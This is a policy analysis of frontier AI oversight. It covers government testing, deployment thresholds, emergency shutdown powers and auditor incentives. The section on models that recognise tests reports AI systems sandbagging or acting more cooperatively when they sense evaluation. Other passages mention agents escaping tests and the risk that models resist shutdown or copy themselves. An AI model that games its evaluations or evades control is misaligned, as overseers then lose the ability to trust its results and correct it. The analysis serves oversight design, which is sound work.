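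| | Access | Time | Models tested | If a developer declines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Before and after release, often with safeguards reduced | Set by agreement | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 | No legal penalty |
| Review under the June order | Before release to trusted partners | Up to 30 days | No public count | No formal penalty, but possible pressure |
| UK AISI | Before release, by agreement | Set by agreement | More than 30 systems by December 2025 | No legal penalty |
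| EU AI Office | By legal demand | Set in each demand | Power dates from August 2026 | Fines |

Europe's AI Office can compel developers to cooperate, but this does not make it the best tester. A developer under legal compulsion may hand over only what is demanded, while one that trusts a technical partner may volunteer that a test has missed something. The power to compel is most useful as a backup, for when a developer stops cooperating or never started. The developers most likely to refuse testing are the ones a government has most reason to test, and the United States and Britain have no power to compel them.

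### How aviation delegates testing

For decades, American aviation regulators have relied on manufacturers to check their own products. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new aircraft design before airlines can fly it, but it lacks the staff to check every part. It therefore authorizes some of the manufacturers' employees to decide, on its behalf, whether a design meets the rules. For many years the FAA mostly appointed these employees individually and dealt with them directly. Under a program it created in 2005, it authorizes the company instead, and the company selects and manages the employees.

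Boeing developed the 737 MAX under this system and under heavy competitive pressure. Its rival Airbus announced a more fuel-efficient version of the A320 in December 2010. When American Airlines, a longtime Boeing customer, ordered hundreds of Airbus jets the next summer, Boeing put aside the idea of a new aircraft and fitted larger engines to its existing 737. Those engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which relied on one sensor at a time and could push the nose down without a command from the pilots.

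Boeing also wanted to spare airlines the cost of retraining pilots in simulators. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if regulators required such training, so it had a reason to make MCAS look like a minor change. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings triggered the software on flights in Indonesia and Ethiopia. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

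The Transportation Committee of the US House of Representatives reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA knew about the session, but none told the agency. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of the authorized employees who responded said they had perceived undue pressure.

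Other investigators found that the FAA had gradually lost track of MCAS. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported that the agency delegated about a third of the certification plans at first and nearly nine in ten by late 2016. During flight testing, Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful and extended it to lower speeds, but key FAA staff didn't learn of these changes. An international panel of regulators concluded in 2019 that nobody at the FAA had examined MCAS as a complete system.

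Congress changed the law in December 2020 but still lets the FAA delegate. The FAA must now approve each authorized employee and let them contact its specialists directly. A supervisor who interferes with their work can be fined. Manufacturers must disclose systems that can change a plane's flight path without the pilot's command. The FAA cannot delegate findings about critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react.

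These changes didn't remove the conflict of interest. In February 2024, an expert panel required by Congress reported that Boeing had reorganized the program, but that managers could still retaliate against authorized employees through pay and layoff rankings. An earlier advisory committee of the Transportation Department had defended delegation as part of a system with an excellent safety record. These views are compatible, because delegation worked for many routine findings and failed on a new feature whose full disclosure would have been expensive.

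### What the comparison supports

With both GPT-5.5 and the 737 MAX, the company changed the product after an outsider had looked at it, and the outsider didn't check the final version. The consequences were very different, and AISI at least knew that the safeguards had changed. But a rule requiring developers to report substantial changes made after testing, and to give the national body time to repeat the affected tests, would address both cases. Repeating the tests for GPT-5.5 might have taken only days, because the jailbreak took six hours to find.

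Congress's other changes also have counterparts in AI. A developer could name the employees responsible for its most important tests, and the law could let them contact the national body without going through their managers. The developer could keep running routine tests, but the national body would run tests of a new kind of ability, or of a new safeguard that the case for release depends on, until it had checked the developer's assumptions.

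The FAA is in a much stronger position than CAISI, though. It can refuse a certificate, so a manufacturer that conceals something risks losing the right to sell the plane. The tests it delegates also have a definite standard. A failure that would destroy an airliner must be extremely improbable, which regulators usually take to mean less than once in a billion flight hours. AI evaluators have no comparable threshold for the chance that a model will help someone start an epidemic. Until they do, a government that delegates a test leaves much of the decision about what counts as passing to whoever runs it.

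### What states can add

States can do most at the last step, by requiring developers to publish results. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk when it releases a new model, and to state how much outside evaluators were involved. The developer must also send the state's emergency agency summaries, normally every three months, of its assessments of the risks from using models inside the company.

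California trusts developers to design and run tests, and has the government verify what they disclose. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, supports this approach but warns that the state will need stronger outside evaluation. A developer's summary of its own tests is only as good as the tests, and the state has little means of checking them. New York's testing program, which relies on public disclosures, has the same difficulty.

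States are better placed to test particular uses. A national body can test whether a model reasons well about medicine in general, but it won't know whether a benefits chatbot gives correct answers about Illinois's eligibility rules, or whether a triage tool works for patients at rural hospitals. The state has the rules, the case records and the staff who know the usual mistakes. It is also often the buyer, so it can require a trial before it signs a contract. If a test reveals a fault in the underlying model, the state can report it to the developer and the national body.

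Ten separate state programs for catastrophic risks would add much less, because programs that send similar questions to the same public version of a model will mostly find the same faults. Suppose each program catches 20% of a model's dangerous faults. Together, the ten would catch about 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰) if their findings were independent, but only 20%, at ten times the cost of one program, if their findings overlapped completely. A single national program with full access that caught 60% would find three times as many faults as the fully overlapping programs. The developer would also have to give unreleased models to only one outside team, so there would be fewer chances of a leak.

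The best reason for states to test anyway is that the national program may be weak or subject to political pressure, and without state testing nobody would notice. One or two additional programs that work differently from the national one would provide enough redundancy. Several states could fund a joint program and require developers to give it deep access as a condition of selling in their markets. This would also help the other states.

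### Shrinking windows and late results

Developers and governments have been shortening pre-release testing. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI gave some testers of a new model less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 two years earlier. The cut in the federal review from 90 days to 30 is weaker evidence, because the 90-day period never took effect. Better tools let testers do more in a day, but some problems still take a long time to find, and a short period leaves no time to check a fix.

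A testing period tied to the release date also misses a growing share of the risk. On November 30, 2026, AISI's leaders wrote to the British prime minister that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. Governments may therefore learn what AI can do long after developers do, according to Inc. Russia (2026). Starting the testing period at a model's first wide internal use would address this and delay release less. CAISI already evaluates some unreleased models, but no American law requires developers to submit them.

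The public often learns of test results late, even when the testers get them on time. On December 1, 2026, AISI announced that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both completed its hardest simulated cyberattack. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks earlier, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. AISI had tested a pre-release version without the public version's safeguards, so OpenAI may have seen the results in time to act on them. But businesses could have used those two weeks to strengthen their defenses. A short delay can be justified if it gives defenders time to fix a specific weakness. But a general finding about a model's ability gives attackers little help, so a national body could publish it on the day of release.

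The same test shows how quickly a good test can become less useful. *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months building the test, and that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours the first time AISI used it. Once a model completes the hardest test available, evaluators know only the minimum level of its ability. National bodies could share the expense of building harder tests, since a simulated company network would be equally useful to evaluators in the US and the UK.

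### Models that recognize a test

If a model detects that it is being tested, the test is a poor guide to how it will behave in real use. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes two ways this can hide danger. The model may deliberately do badly on a test of its abilities, or it may act more cooperatively than it otherwise would.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warned that outsiders are losing some of their ways to oversee AI systems. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it. In an earlier study, AISI found that every model it tested could reliably tell the test scenarios from real use when asked.

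Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during its own safety audits to see whether the model acted on the possibility that it was being tested, rather than only considering it. In 43% of the transcripts, the company found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But Anthropic did not estimate whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, an omission that *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes.

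The effect could be large. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks, but recognizes 90% of tests and never misbehaves in those. Testers would see misbehavior in only 0.2% of runs, a tenth of the true rate. They could discard every run in which the model suspected a test, but if it suspects one 96% of the time, a thousand runs leave only 40. If the model behaves well in all 40, its true misbehavior rate could still be about 7%, at 95% confidence. A thousand usable runs without misbehavior would lower that limit to 0.3%. Testers could also fail to discard some runs, because a model can suspect a test without writing the suspicion down.

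Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI researchers compared how six models responded to warnings in a test and in similar real work with the company's coding tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the models mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test cases and in 5% to 23% of real ones. Yet they heeded warnings 10 to 37 percentage points less often in the test.

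Success depended on how the models interpreted the test's purpose. They succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly identified it as a test of heeding warnings, but only 23% of the time when they mistook it for a test of resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they treated the warning as a trick. The researchers could match test cases to real ones only approximately, but models that did better on the test also tended to do better in real use. Such a test can therefore rank models even if its percentages are wrong.

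More realistic tests make models less likely to suspect that they are being tested, but only for a time. In a simulated workplace that AISI built for coding agents, models considered whether they were being tested much less often than in an earlier tool. But OpenAI has found that newer models can recognize settings that looked real to earlier ones, so evaluators have to keep making tests more realistic. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deceptive behavior, warns that models' ability to recognize tests could undermine the evidence from evaluations unless testers find ways to reduce its effect.

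Models' ability to recognize tests affects who can run a useful one. Anyone can send questions to a public model, but a tester needs the weights to look for signs that the model has recognized a test when its output doesn't show it, and the developer's usage records to check whether the model behaves the same way in tests as in real work. The developer has both. A national body can get them by agreement or, in the EU, may be able to demand them. A state program that works only with public versions can get neither, so its results will become less reliable as models get better at recognizing tests.

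## Assigning deployment thresholds and the power to stop a model

Test results protect people only if someone acts on them. Suppose a developer has promised not to release any model that helps novices complete more than 25% of a mock weapons exercise, and its new model gets them to 27%. Better safeguards would take six weeks to build, and a rival will release a similar model in four. People then have to settle four things:

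- where the line lies, which could be 25% or some other figure;
- whether the model has crossed it, since a gap of two points may be chance;
- whether to release the model;
- whether to order a halt if the developer goes ahead.

A developer that controls everything except the power to stop a model can still beat its rival by raising the threshold to 30%, attributing the extra two percentage points to chance, or releasing the model with unfinished safeguards. Existing and proposed laws divide these decisions differently.

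| | Where the line lies | Whether the model has crossed it | Release | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Developer | Developer | Developer | No state stop order |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Developer, within federal minimum requirements | Developer; a licensed verifier also checks the largest companies | Developer | Secretary of Commerce |
| California's November 2026 proposals | State sets a minimum | Developer and a licensed evaluator | Developer, if it meets the standards | Developer first, then the state |
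| EU AI Act | Developer | Developer; AI Office can check | Developer | European Commission, through a request backed by fines |
| US drug approval | Congress and the regulator | Regulator | Regulator | Regulator or health secretary |

### Why legislators let developers draw the line

California first considered a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and then convened a group of experts, whose leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist and prominent opponent of the bill. The group's *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) became the basis for SB 53.

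In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues explain the reasoning behind SB 53 as a response to an "evidence dilemma". Lawmakers who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets developers design their own precautions and makes them disclose the evidence, which lawmakers can use to write better rules later. This was a reasonable choice in 2025, because a legislature that wrote a threshold such as "25% of a mock weapons exercise" into law would have had to amend it whenever testers improved the exercise.

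TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’* quotes the experts' warning that the chance to set up effective rules "may not remain open indefinitely".

Letting developers set their own deployment thresholds is riskiest when rivals are close behind. Suppose a model will bring in $10 billion a year after running costs. Releasing it a week early is worth about $190 million, while California's maximum penalty for breaking a published framework is $1 million per violation. The developer may not have to break its framework, because it can change the document, and some frameworks already allow weaker safeguards when a competitor goes first. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would leave much of this problem in place because it gives a large developer 30 days after a significant change to its framework to publish a justification. The company in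 the opening example could change its threshold, release the model and publish its justification after the rival's launch.

New York's legislature tried to set a deployment threshold that developers could not change by editing their own frameworks. The version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 barred a large developer from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The developer would still have judged its own model first, but the attorney general could have sued, and a court would have made the final decision on what was unreasonable. The March 2026 rewrite of the act removed this prohibition.

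The "unreasonable risk" bar was vague. A developer could not have known in advance what a judge would accept, and a ruling might have come years after the release. But the replacement has no outside standard for release. It would have been better for an expert agency to turn "unreasonable risk" into specific limits and update them as testing improved.

### What permission before release requires

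American regulators decide whether a new drug can be sold or a nuclear plant can operate. Under a 1938 law, a company had to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe, and could start selling it after 60 days unless the agency objected. The sedative thalidomide then caused thousands of birth defects, mostly abroad, and in 1962 Congress began requiring companies to wait for the FDA's approval and to show from controlled studies that the drug works. The agency now aims to decide on most new drugs within about ten months of accepting an application.

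Nuclear licensing is slower and more intrusive. Nobody may run a power reactor in the United States without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which posts inspectors at each plant and must approve important design changes. The company behind two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied for its license in 2008 and received it in 2012.

To run either system, a regulator needs the legal power to refuse, a standard for passing, a kind of evidence that experts accept, enough staff to answer by a deadline, and control over later changes to the product. Above all, AI regulators lack the standard and the evidence. A controlled trial can show how often a drug harms patients, but no trial can measure the chance that one user in 100 million will start an epidemic with an AI model's help. An AI model may also behave differently because it is being tested, which a drug does not.

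Speed is another reason not to copy these systems. Developers release new models every few months, so a ten-month review would often approve a model that its developer had already replaced. Regulators may also be too cautious, because the public blames them for a dangerous product they approved but rarely notices a useful one they delayed. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the 1962 law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half without making them noticeably more effective. Officials could also use approvals to reward friendly companies. And requiring approval before sale would not prevent a model from escaping while its developer is still using it internally.

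Even so, a permission rule binds every developer that sells in the country, so a careful one doesn't lose its place by waiting.

One compromise, modeled on the 1938 rule, would require a developer to notify the national body when its model comes near a dangerous level of ability. The developer could release the model after 30 days unless the body objected. The FDA still uses such a rule for first trials of drugs in people. A proposed California ballot initiative has a similar design, according to the state's Legislative Analyst's Office. Under it, a state commission would receive notices of planned increases in AI capability and could delay some of them. If the national body were understaffed, the 30 days might pass without a review, so the law could let it extend the period once if it published its reasons.

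### The halt of June 2026

The federal government stopped two frontier models in 2026 without a law written for the purpose. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) write in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it began when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told the Treasury secretary about a jailbreak in Anthropic's Fable 5. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw both Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, arguing that the jailbreak was too narrow to justify cutting off all users. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export-control law to bar foreign nationals from both models.

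According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government's letter did not give details of the security concern. The company could not tell foreign users from Americans in real time, so it disabled both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. The government let about 100 vetted American organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30.

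A national government can evidently act fast, but officials seem not to have decided what Anthropic had to do to end the halt. Lau and colleagues report that the White House first demanded a guarantee that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of Anthropic's frontier models, which security experts said might be impossible. Two weeks later the department accepted much less, including a safeguard against the particular jailbreak.

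The legal basis was also uncertain. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) found the authority plausible but the facts unclear, while an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog questioned whether access to a model counts as an export. CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, argued that the halt hurt people using the models to defend against cyberattacks. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) complained that the government had no proportionate remedy.

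The episode strengthens the case for a national power to stop models, and equally the case for setting out that power in writing. Officials used whatever authority was available, and would probably do so again in a real emergency.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary of Commerce the power to stop models that present an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary would use this power in two stages.

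| | Provisional order | Final order |
|---|---|---|
| What the Secretary needs | A preliminary determination | A written finding with facts and reasons |
| Warning to the developer | Notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent | A provisional order must already be in force |
| Longest duration | 45 days | 90 days, renewable on a new finding |
| Where the developer can object | A hearing in the department | Federal court in Washington, D.C. |
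| Publication | Not required | Required, with redactions |

A developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to decide. A provisional order lapses seven days after that decision unless a final order replaces it, so a developer that applies on the first day can limit the provisional order to 37 days. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. But the Secretary may choose an officer to run the hearing, and the Secretary makes the final determination.

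Under the bill, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except on constitutional claims. A Secretary could therefore halt a model for more than a month, let the order lapse and never have to defend it before a judge. The bill limits this abuse by forbidding a second provisional order on the same facts. A court could set aside a final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, and a lawsuit would not automatically suspend the order.

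An order under the bill could stop training or internal use as well as sales. It would normally extend to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not evade it by renaming the model. It could also suspend only one feature, or access for one group of users. That would fill the gap Rasser complained about, at least for emergencies.

A person who violates an order could pay up to $10 million a day for each violation. The model in the earlier example earns $27 million a day, so a single continuing violation could be profitable. The other sanctions are stronger. A court must order a violator to comply, and anyone who willfully breaks an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

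The word "imminent" doesn't settle how early the Secretary could act. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. Read literally, these definitions would allow an order while the disaster was still unlikely or far off, though a court might well require more. Fathom, which supports the bill, interprets the power as a last-moment measure and wants the government to have tools to make companies fix weaknesses earlier.

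Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over an order issued any other way. This rule might not have prevented the June halt, because officials used export controls and cited national security, which they could argue is a different ground from imminent catastrophic risk.

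The choice of official is also open to question. The Secretary of Commerce, who could overrule the new Under Secretary for AI Security, leads a department that exists largely to promote American business and may therefore hesitate to stop a leading company's best product. An independent commission would have less reason to hesitate, though it might decide more slowly.

### What a halt costs and who pays

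Suppose that stopping a model costs $2 million a day in lost sales and lost use. A 45-day order then costs $90 million, which is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a $1 billion loss by at least 9 percentage points. If a 90-day final order follows, the halt lasts 135 days, costs $270 million, and must lower that chance by at least 27 points. Each 90-day renewal costs another $180 million, which is a good reason to require a new finding every time.

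A decision maker that counts only its own costs and protection will use a different threshold. The shares in this table are invented, and they overlap because the developer is also part of its state and country.

| Decision maker | Share of the cost it counts | Share of the harm it counts | Reduction in risk it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| A body for everyone affected, worldwide | 100% | 100% | 9 points |
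| National body | 90% | 60% | 13.5 points |
| Host state, where the developer is based | 40% | 8% | 45 points |
| Another state | 2% | 3% | 6 points |
| Developer | 60% | 5% | No reduction is enough |

The developer would never halt the model, because a halt would cost it $54 million and it would bear only $50 million of the harm even if the disaster were certain. The host state would refuse a halt that cut the risk by 30 percentage points, although that halt would be worth more than three times its cost. The other state would order a halt that cut the risk by only 7 points, which is too little to justify the cost. The national body is somewhat too reluctant to order a halt, because it ignores harm to foreigners. The other state's threshold is nearer than the national body's to the break-even level of 9 points, but only because its small shares of the cost and the harm happen to be similar.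 The national body is the only government in the table that counts most of the cost and most of the harm.

If $1.5 million of the $2 million daily loss is sales that move to other American developers, the country loses only $500,000 a day, and the halt pays for itself at 2.25 points. The host state still loses the full $2 million if those developers are in other states. But if customers move to a model with the same fault, the halt removes very little risk. A national body can order every affected developer to stop at once, and it should do so when their models share the fault.

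Halting a very successful model costs much more. At $27 million a day, a 45-day halt costs about $1.2 billion. A halt that lowers the probability of harm by 9 percentage points is then worthwhile only if the harm would cause a loss of nearly $14 billion or more. Partial restrictions are therefore valuable, because disabling only the dangerous feature may remove most of the risk at a small part of the cost.

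These figures support giving a national body the decision to halt a model. Developers should still have a duty to act first, because they can shut one off in minutes.

### California's proposals

California may adopt a shutdown requirement for AI models before any federal law does. In September 2026, after AI agents had escaped from tests and attacked outside systems, Governor Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). CalMatters noted that he was reviving the shutdown requirement he had vetoed two years earlier. State agencies and four outside experts delivered their recommendations in November.

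California's proposals would stop developers from setting their own deployment thresholds. In *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the Governor of California says the state, "not companies themselves", should set baseline standards. Licensed evaluators would check companies both during training and after release. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, adds that companies would have to prove they comply. If a company couldn't, a court could forbid it to develop its models further until it did. California would not require permission for every release, but it could impose a similar restriction on a company that failed to prove compliance.

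Each developer would need a tested plan for switching off its models, including a check that a model could not resist shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. The state would use its shutdown power only if the developer failed to act. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. On this point California's plan is fairer to developers than section 8, which keeps most challenges out of court until a final order.

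The third proposal concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. Companies would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, and the state could cap the share they devote to AI that does AI research. A company using 40% of its computing power this way would have to cut back sharply under a 10% cap, but it could return to the original amount once its total capacity had quadrupled. A cap on the absolute amount would not loosen as the company grew, although more efficient methods would weaken either kind of cap. Wiblin, who strongly supports the plan, also warns that companies could relabel AI research as something else.

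A cap belongs at the national level more clearly than a shutdown order does. A shutdown order responds to one known danger and can end in days, whereas a cap would hold back a whole line of research for months or years while competitors abroad continued. Only a national government can negotiate with those competitors' governments. The strongest argument for letting California impose a cap anyway is that the federal government shows no sign of acting and most of the leading developers' research staff work in the state.

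California's willingness to go this far counts against the prediction in the table above that a host state will be the most reluctant government. Public opinion may explain it. Wiblin reports that about three-quarters of Californians wanted the government to require safety testing even before the recent incidents, and voters who fear a catastrophe may not care much about the state's share of the cost. The prediction may still prove right at the next stage, when legislators face specific objections from individual companies. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has endorsed standards, verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority, but left out the cap.

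None of this is law. CalMatters reports that legislators can introduce bills from December 7. A bill that passes in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, unless two-thirds of each house agree to make it effective immediately or the governor calls a special session.

### How far a state order reaches

California has unusual power over training and internal use because many of the people who do this work are there. If engineers in San Francisco run a training job on computers in Texas, California can order the engineers to stop. If a company only sells in Illinois, that state could at most make safe training a condition of sale, and it would have trouble checking compliance.

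States have some power to set such conditions. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped pens, even though most of the farms were in other states. But that law governed sales inside California, so the ruling is little help to a state that wants to stop a company in Texas from serving a customer in Ohio. Wiblin expects companies to argue that the shutdown power reaches beyond California's borders and violates free speech and due process. To avoid the first objection, one proposed initiative filed with the California Attorney General excludes activity that takes place wholly outside the state and has no material connection to its users, facilities or staff. A federal law might also displace a state's power, depending on its wording.

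An order that covers only a state's own residents achieves much less. If Californians are 12% of a model's users and all users are equally likely to misuse it, blocking them removes at most about 1 of the 9 percentage points in the example. Determined attackers can disguise their location or use the model from Nevada. The June halt became worldwide because Anthropic couldn't sort users by nationality. Sorting them by location is easier, so a developer would probably comply with a state order by blocking that state alone.

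The European Union faces the same limit on a larger scale. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover for refusing. For a company with $40 billion in turnover, that is $1.2 billion, well above the $450 million that one violation of a section 8 order could cost over 45 days. But the power applies to the European market, so a developer that withdraws a model there can keep selling it elsewhere. The act also largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market.

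No government can recall every copy of a model that is already running on other people's computers. California's recommendations acknowledge this, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. An emergency order can work for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, because the developer can switch it off. But if the developer publishes the weights, anyone can download them and keep using the model after the order. For such models, the only effective decision is the one made before release, so a national notice period is easiest to justify for them.

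## Assigning audits of developers

Governments will rarely use emergency orders, so the public mostly depends on developers to keep the promises in their frameworks, and on someone outside the company to notice when they don't. An auditor can check whether the developer ran the tests it promised, acted on the results and reported them honestly.

Illinois has ordered audits without setting up a way to approve auditors. In September 2026 California's Governor Newsom signed two laws that regulate auditors but don't require developers to hire one. SB 813 requires a state agency to write rules by January 2028 for designating independent verification organizations, which developers may choose whether to use (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029, after which auditors must register before selling audits of compliance with state law (CalMatters,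 *AB 1405*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, still before the U.S. House of Representatives, would both require audits and license auditors, but it would license only those that assess the very largest developers.

| | Illinois, from 2028 | California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | FRONTIER Act, annual audit | FRONTIER Act, continuing assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have one | Large developers | Nobody | Large developers | Very large developers |
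| What the auditor judges | Compliance with the act, including the developer's own framework | A model's risks, or compliance with state law | Compliance with the developer's framework | Whether the precautions are adequate |
| Who picks and pays the auditor | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, from a licensed list |
| Who approves the auditor | Nobody | State agency | Nobody | Under Secretary of Commerce |
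| Who gets the report | State officials and the public, with redactions | Client | Officials and the public, with redactions | Under Secretary in full; states and the public with redactions |
| What a bad auditor can lose | No license to lose | Designation or registration | No license to lose | License |

### Checking promises or judging precautions

Illinois has chosen the easier kind of audit. The act requires the auditor to say whether the developer has substantially complied and to assess its internal controls (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). According to Latham & Watkins, the report must also explain each material deviation and examine whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the framework.

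Auditing a company against its own framework works well when the framework's promises are specific. If a company commits to repeating its biological weapons tests whenever it quadruples its training compute, an auditor can ask for the dates and find a missing test. But some frameworks say only that the company "may" seek advice from outside experts, and NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out that nobody can meaningfully audit such a commitment. Audits could even make frameworks vaguer, because a company that promises less is less likely to fail. A government that wants useful audits therefore has to say how specific the promises must be. Illinois lists the subjects a framework must cover. The FRONTIER Act would go further by having the Under Secretary set minimum requirements within 180 days of enactment.

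The bill's continuing assessment requires a verification organization to make a harder judgment about whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose the organization values a model's benefits at $20 billion. If it puts the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe at 1%, the expected harm is $10 billion and the model passes. At 3%, the expected harm is $30 billion and the model fails. Two competent organizations could easily differ by that much, and a developer that can choose between them would prefer the one with the lower estimate.

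At a panel in December 2026, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, said lawmakers should first define what an audit would measure, and suggested drawing on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His objection is a good one against assessments of whether a developer's framework is adequate, but much weaker against compliance audits, which can check the developer against the framework it already has. So it makes sense to require compliance audits of every large developer first, and to reserve adequacy assessments for the few companies whose mistakes could do the most damage.

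### When factories stopped choosing their auditors

In every design in the table, the developer picks and pays the auditor. The best evidence on whether this matters comes from pollution control in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Factories there with a high potential to pollute had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system, and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

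They divided 473 factories at random into two groups of similar size. One group kept the old system. In the other, they made several changes over two years:

- they assigned each factory an auditor at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee;
- other engineers returned to a random sample of factories and repeated the measurements;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

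Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air. The researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading complied. Factories responded by cutting their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest ones. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the false reports came mainly from the auditors' incentives and not from a few dishonest people.

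The experiment changed the assignment, the payment and the checking together, so we can't separate their effects. A government that copied only the flat fee might get much less of the benefit.

A second study suggests that competition between auditors can make them more lenient. In New York, drivers choose where to take their cars for an emissions test, and the state limits what a station can charge. Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce and colleagues examined 28 million tests at more than 11,000 stations in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013). Stations with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. This was not an experiment, and places with many stations may differ in other ways. But the pattern makes sense, because drivers want to pass and a station that can't cut its price can still attract them by being lenient.

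Fathom's hope that competing verifiers will keep improving their methods depends on who chooses the verifier. If developers choose, verifiers will compete partly on leniency. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, report every year on barriers to a competitive market in verification and on threats to verifiers' independence. These two concerns can conflict, because having more verifiers shortens the wait for an assessment but also makes it easier for a developer to find a lenient verifier, unless someone else assigns them.

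### A market with few clients and few auditors

Frontier AI has far fewer firms to audit than Gujarat, which had hundreds of factories. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes a handful of large developers and a handful of small evaluators, mostly nonprofits, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. In a market this small, each client matters a great deal to an evaluator.

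Suppose a verification organization has three clients and expects $10 million of profit from each contract over its life. A critical report raises the chance of losing the client by 40 percentage points, which is an expected loss of $4 million. The government repeats one assessment in five and detects half of the softened reports it checks. An organization that softens its report therefore has a 10% chance of losing its license and all $30 million of profit, which is an expected loss of $3 million. Since this is less than the $4 million it expects to lose from a critical report, the organization is better off softening the report.

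The government could repeat 40% of assessments, which would raise the auditor's expected loss to $6 million. Or it could stop the developer from choosing its auditor, which would remove most of the $4 million temptation. A large accounting firm with 300 such clients would risk $3 billion, so even the original checks would easily deter it. Rules borrowed from financial auditing may therefore be too weak for AI.

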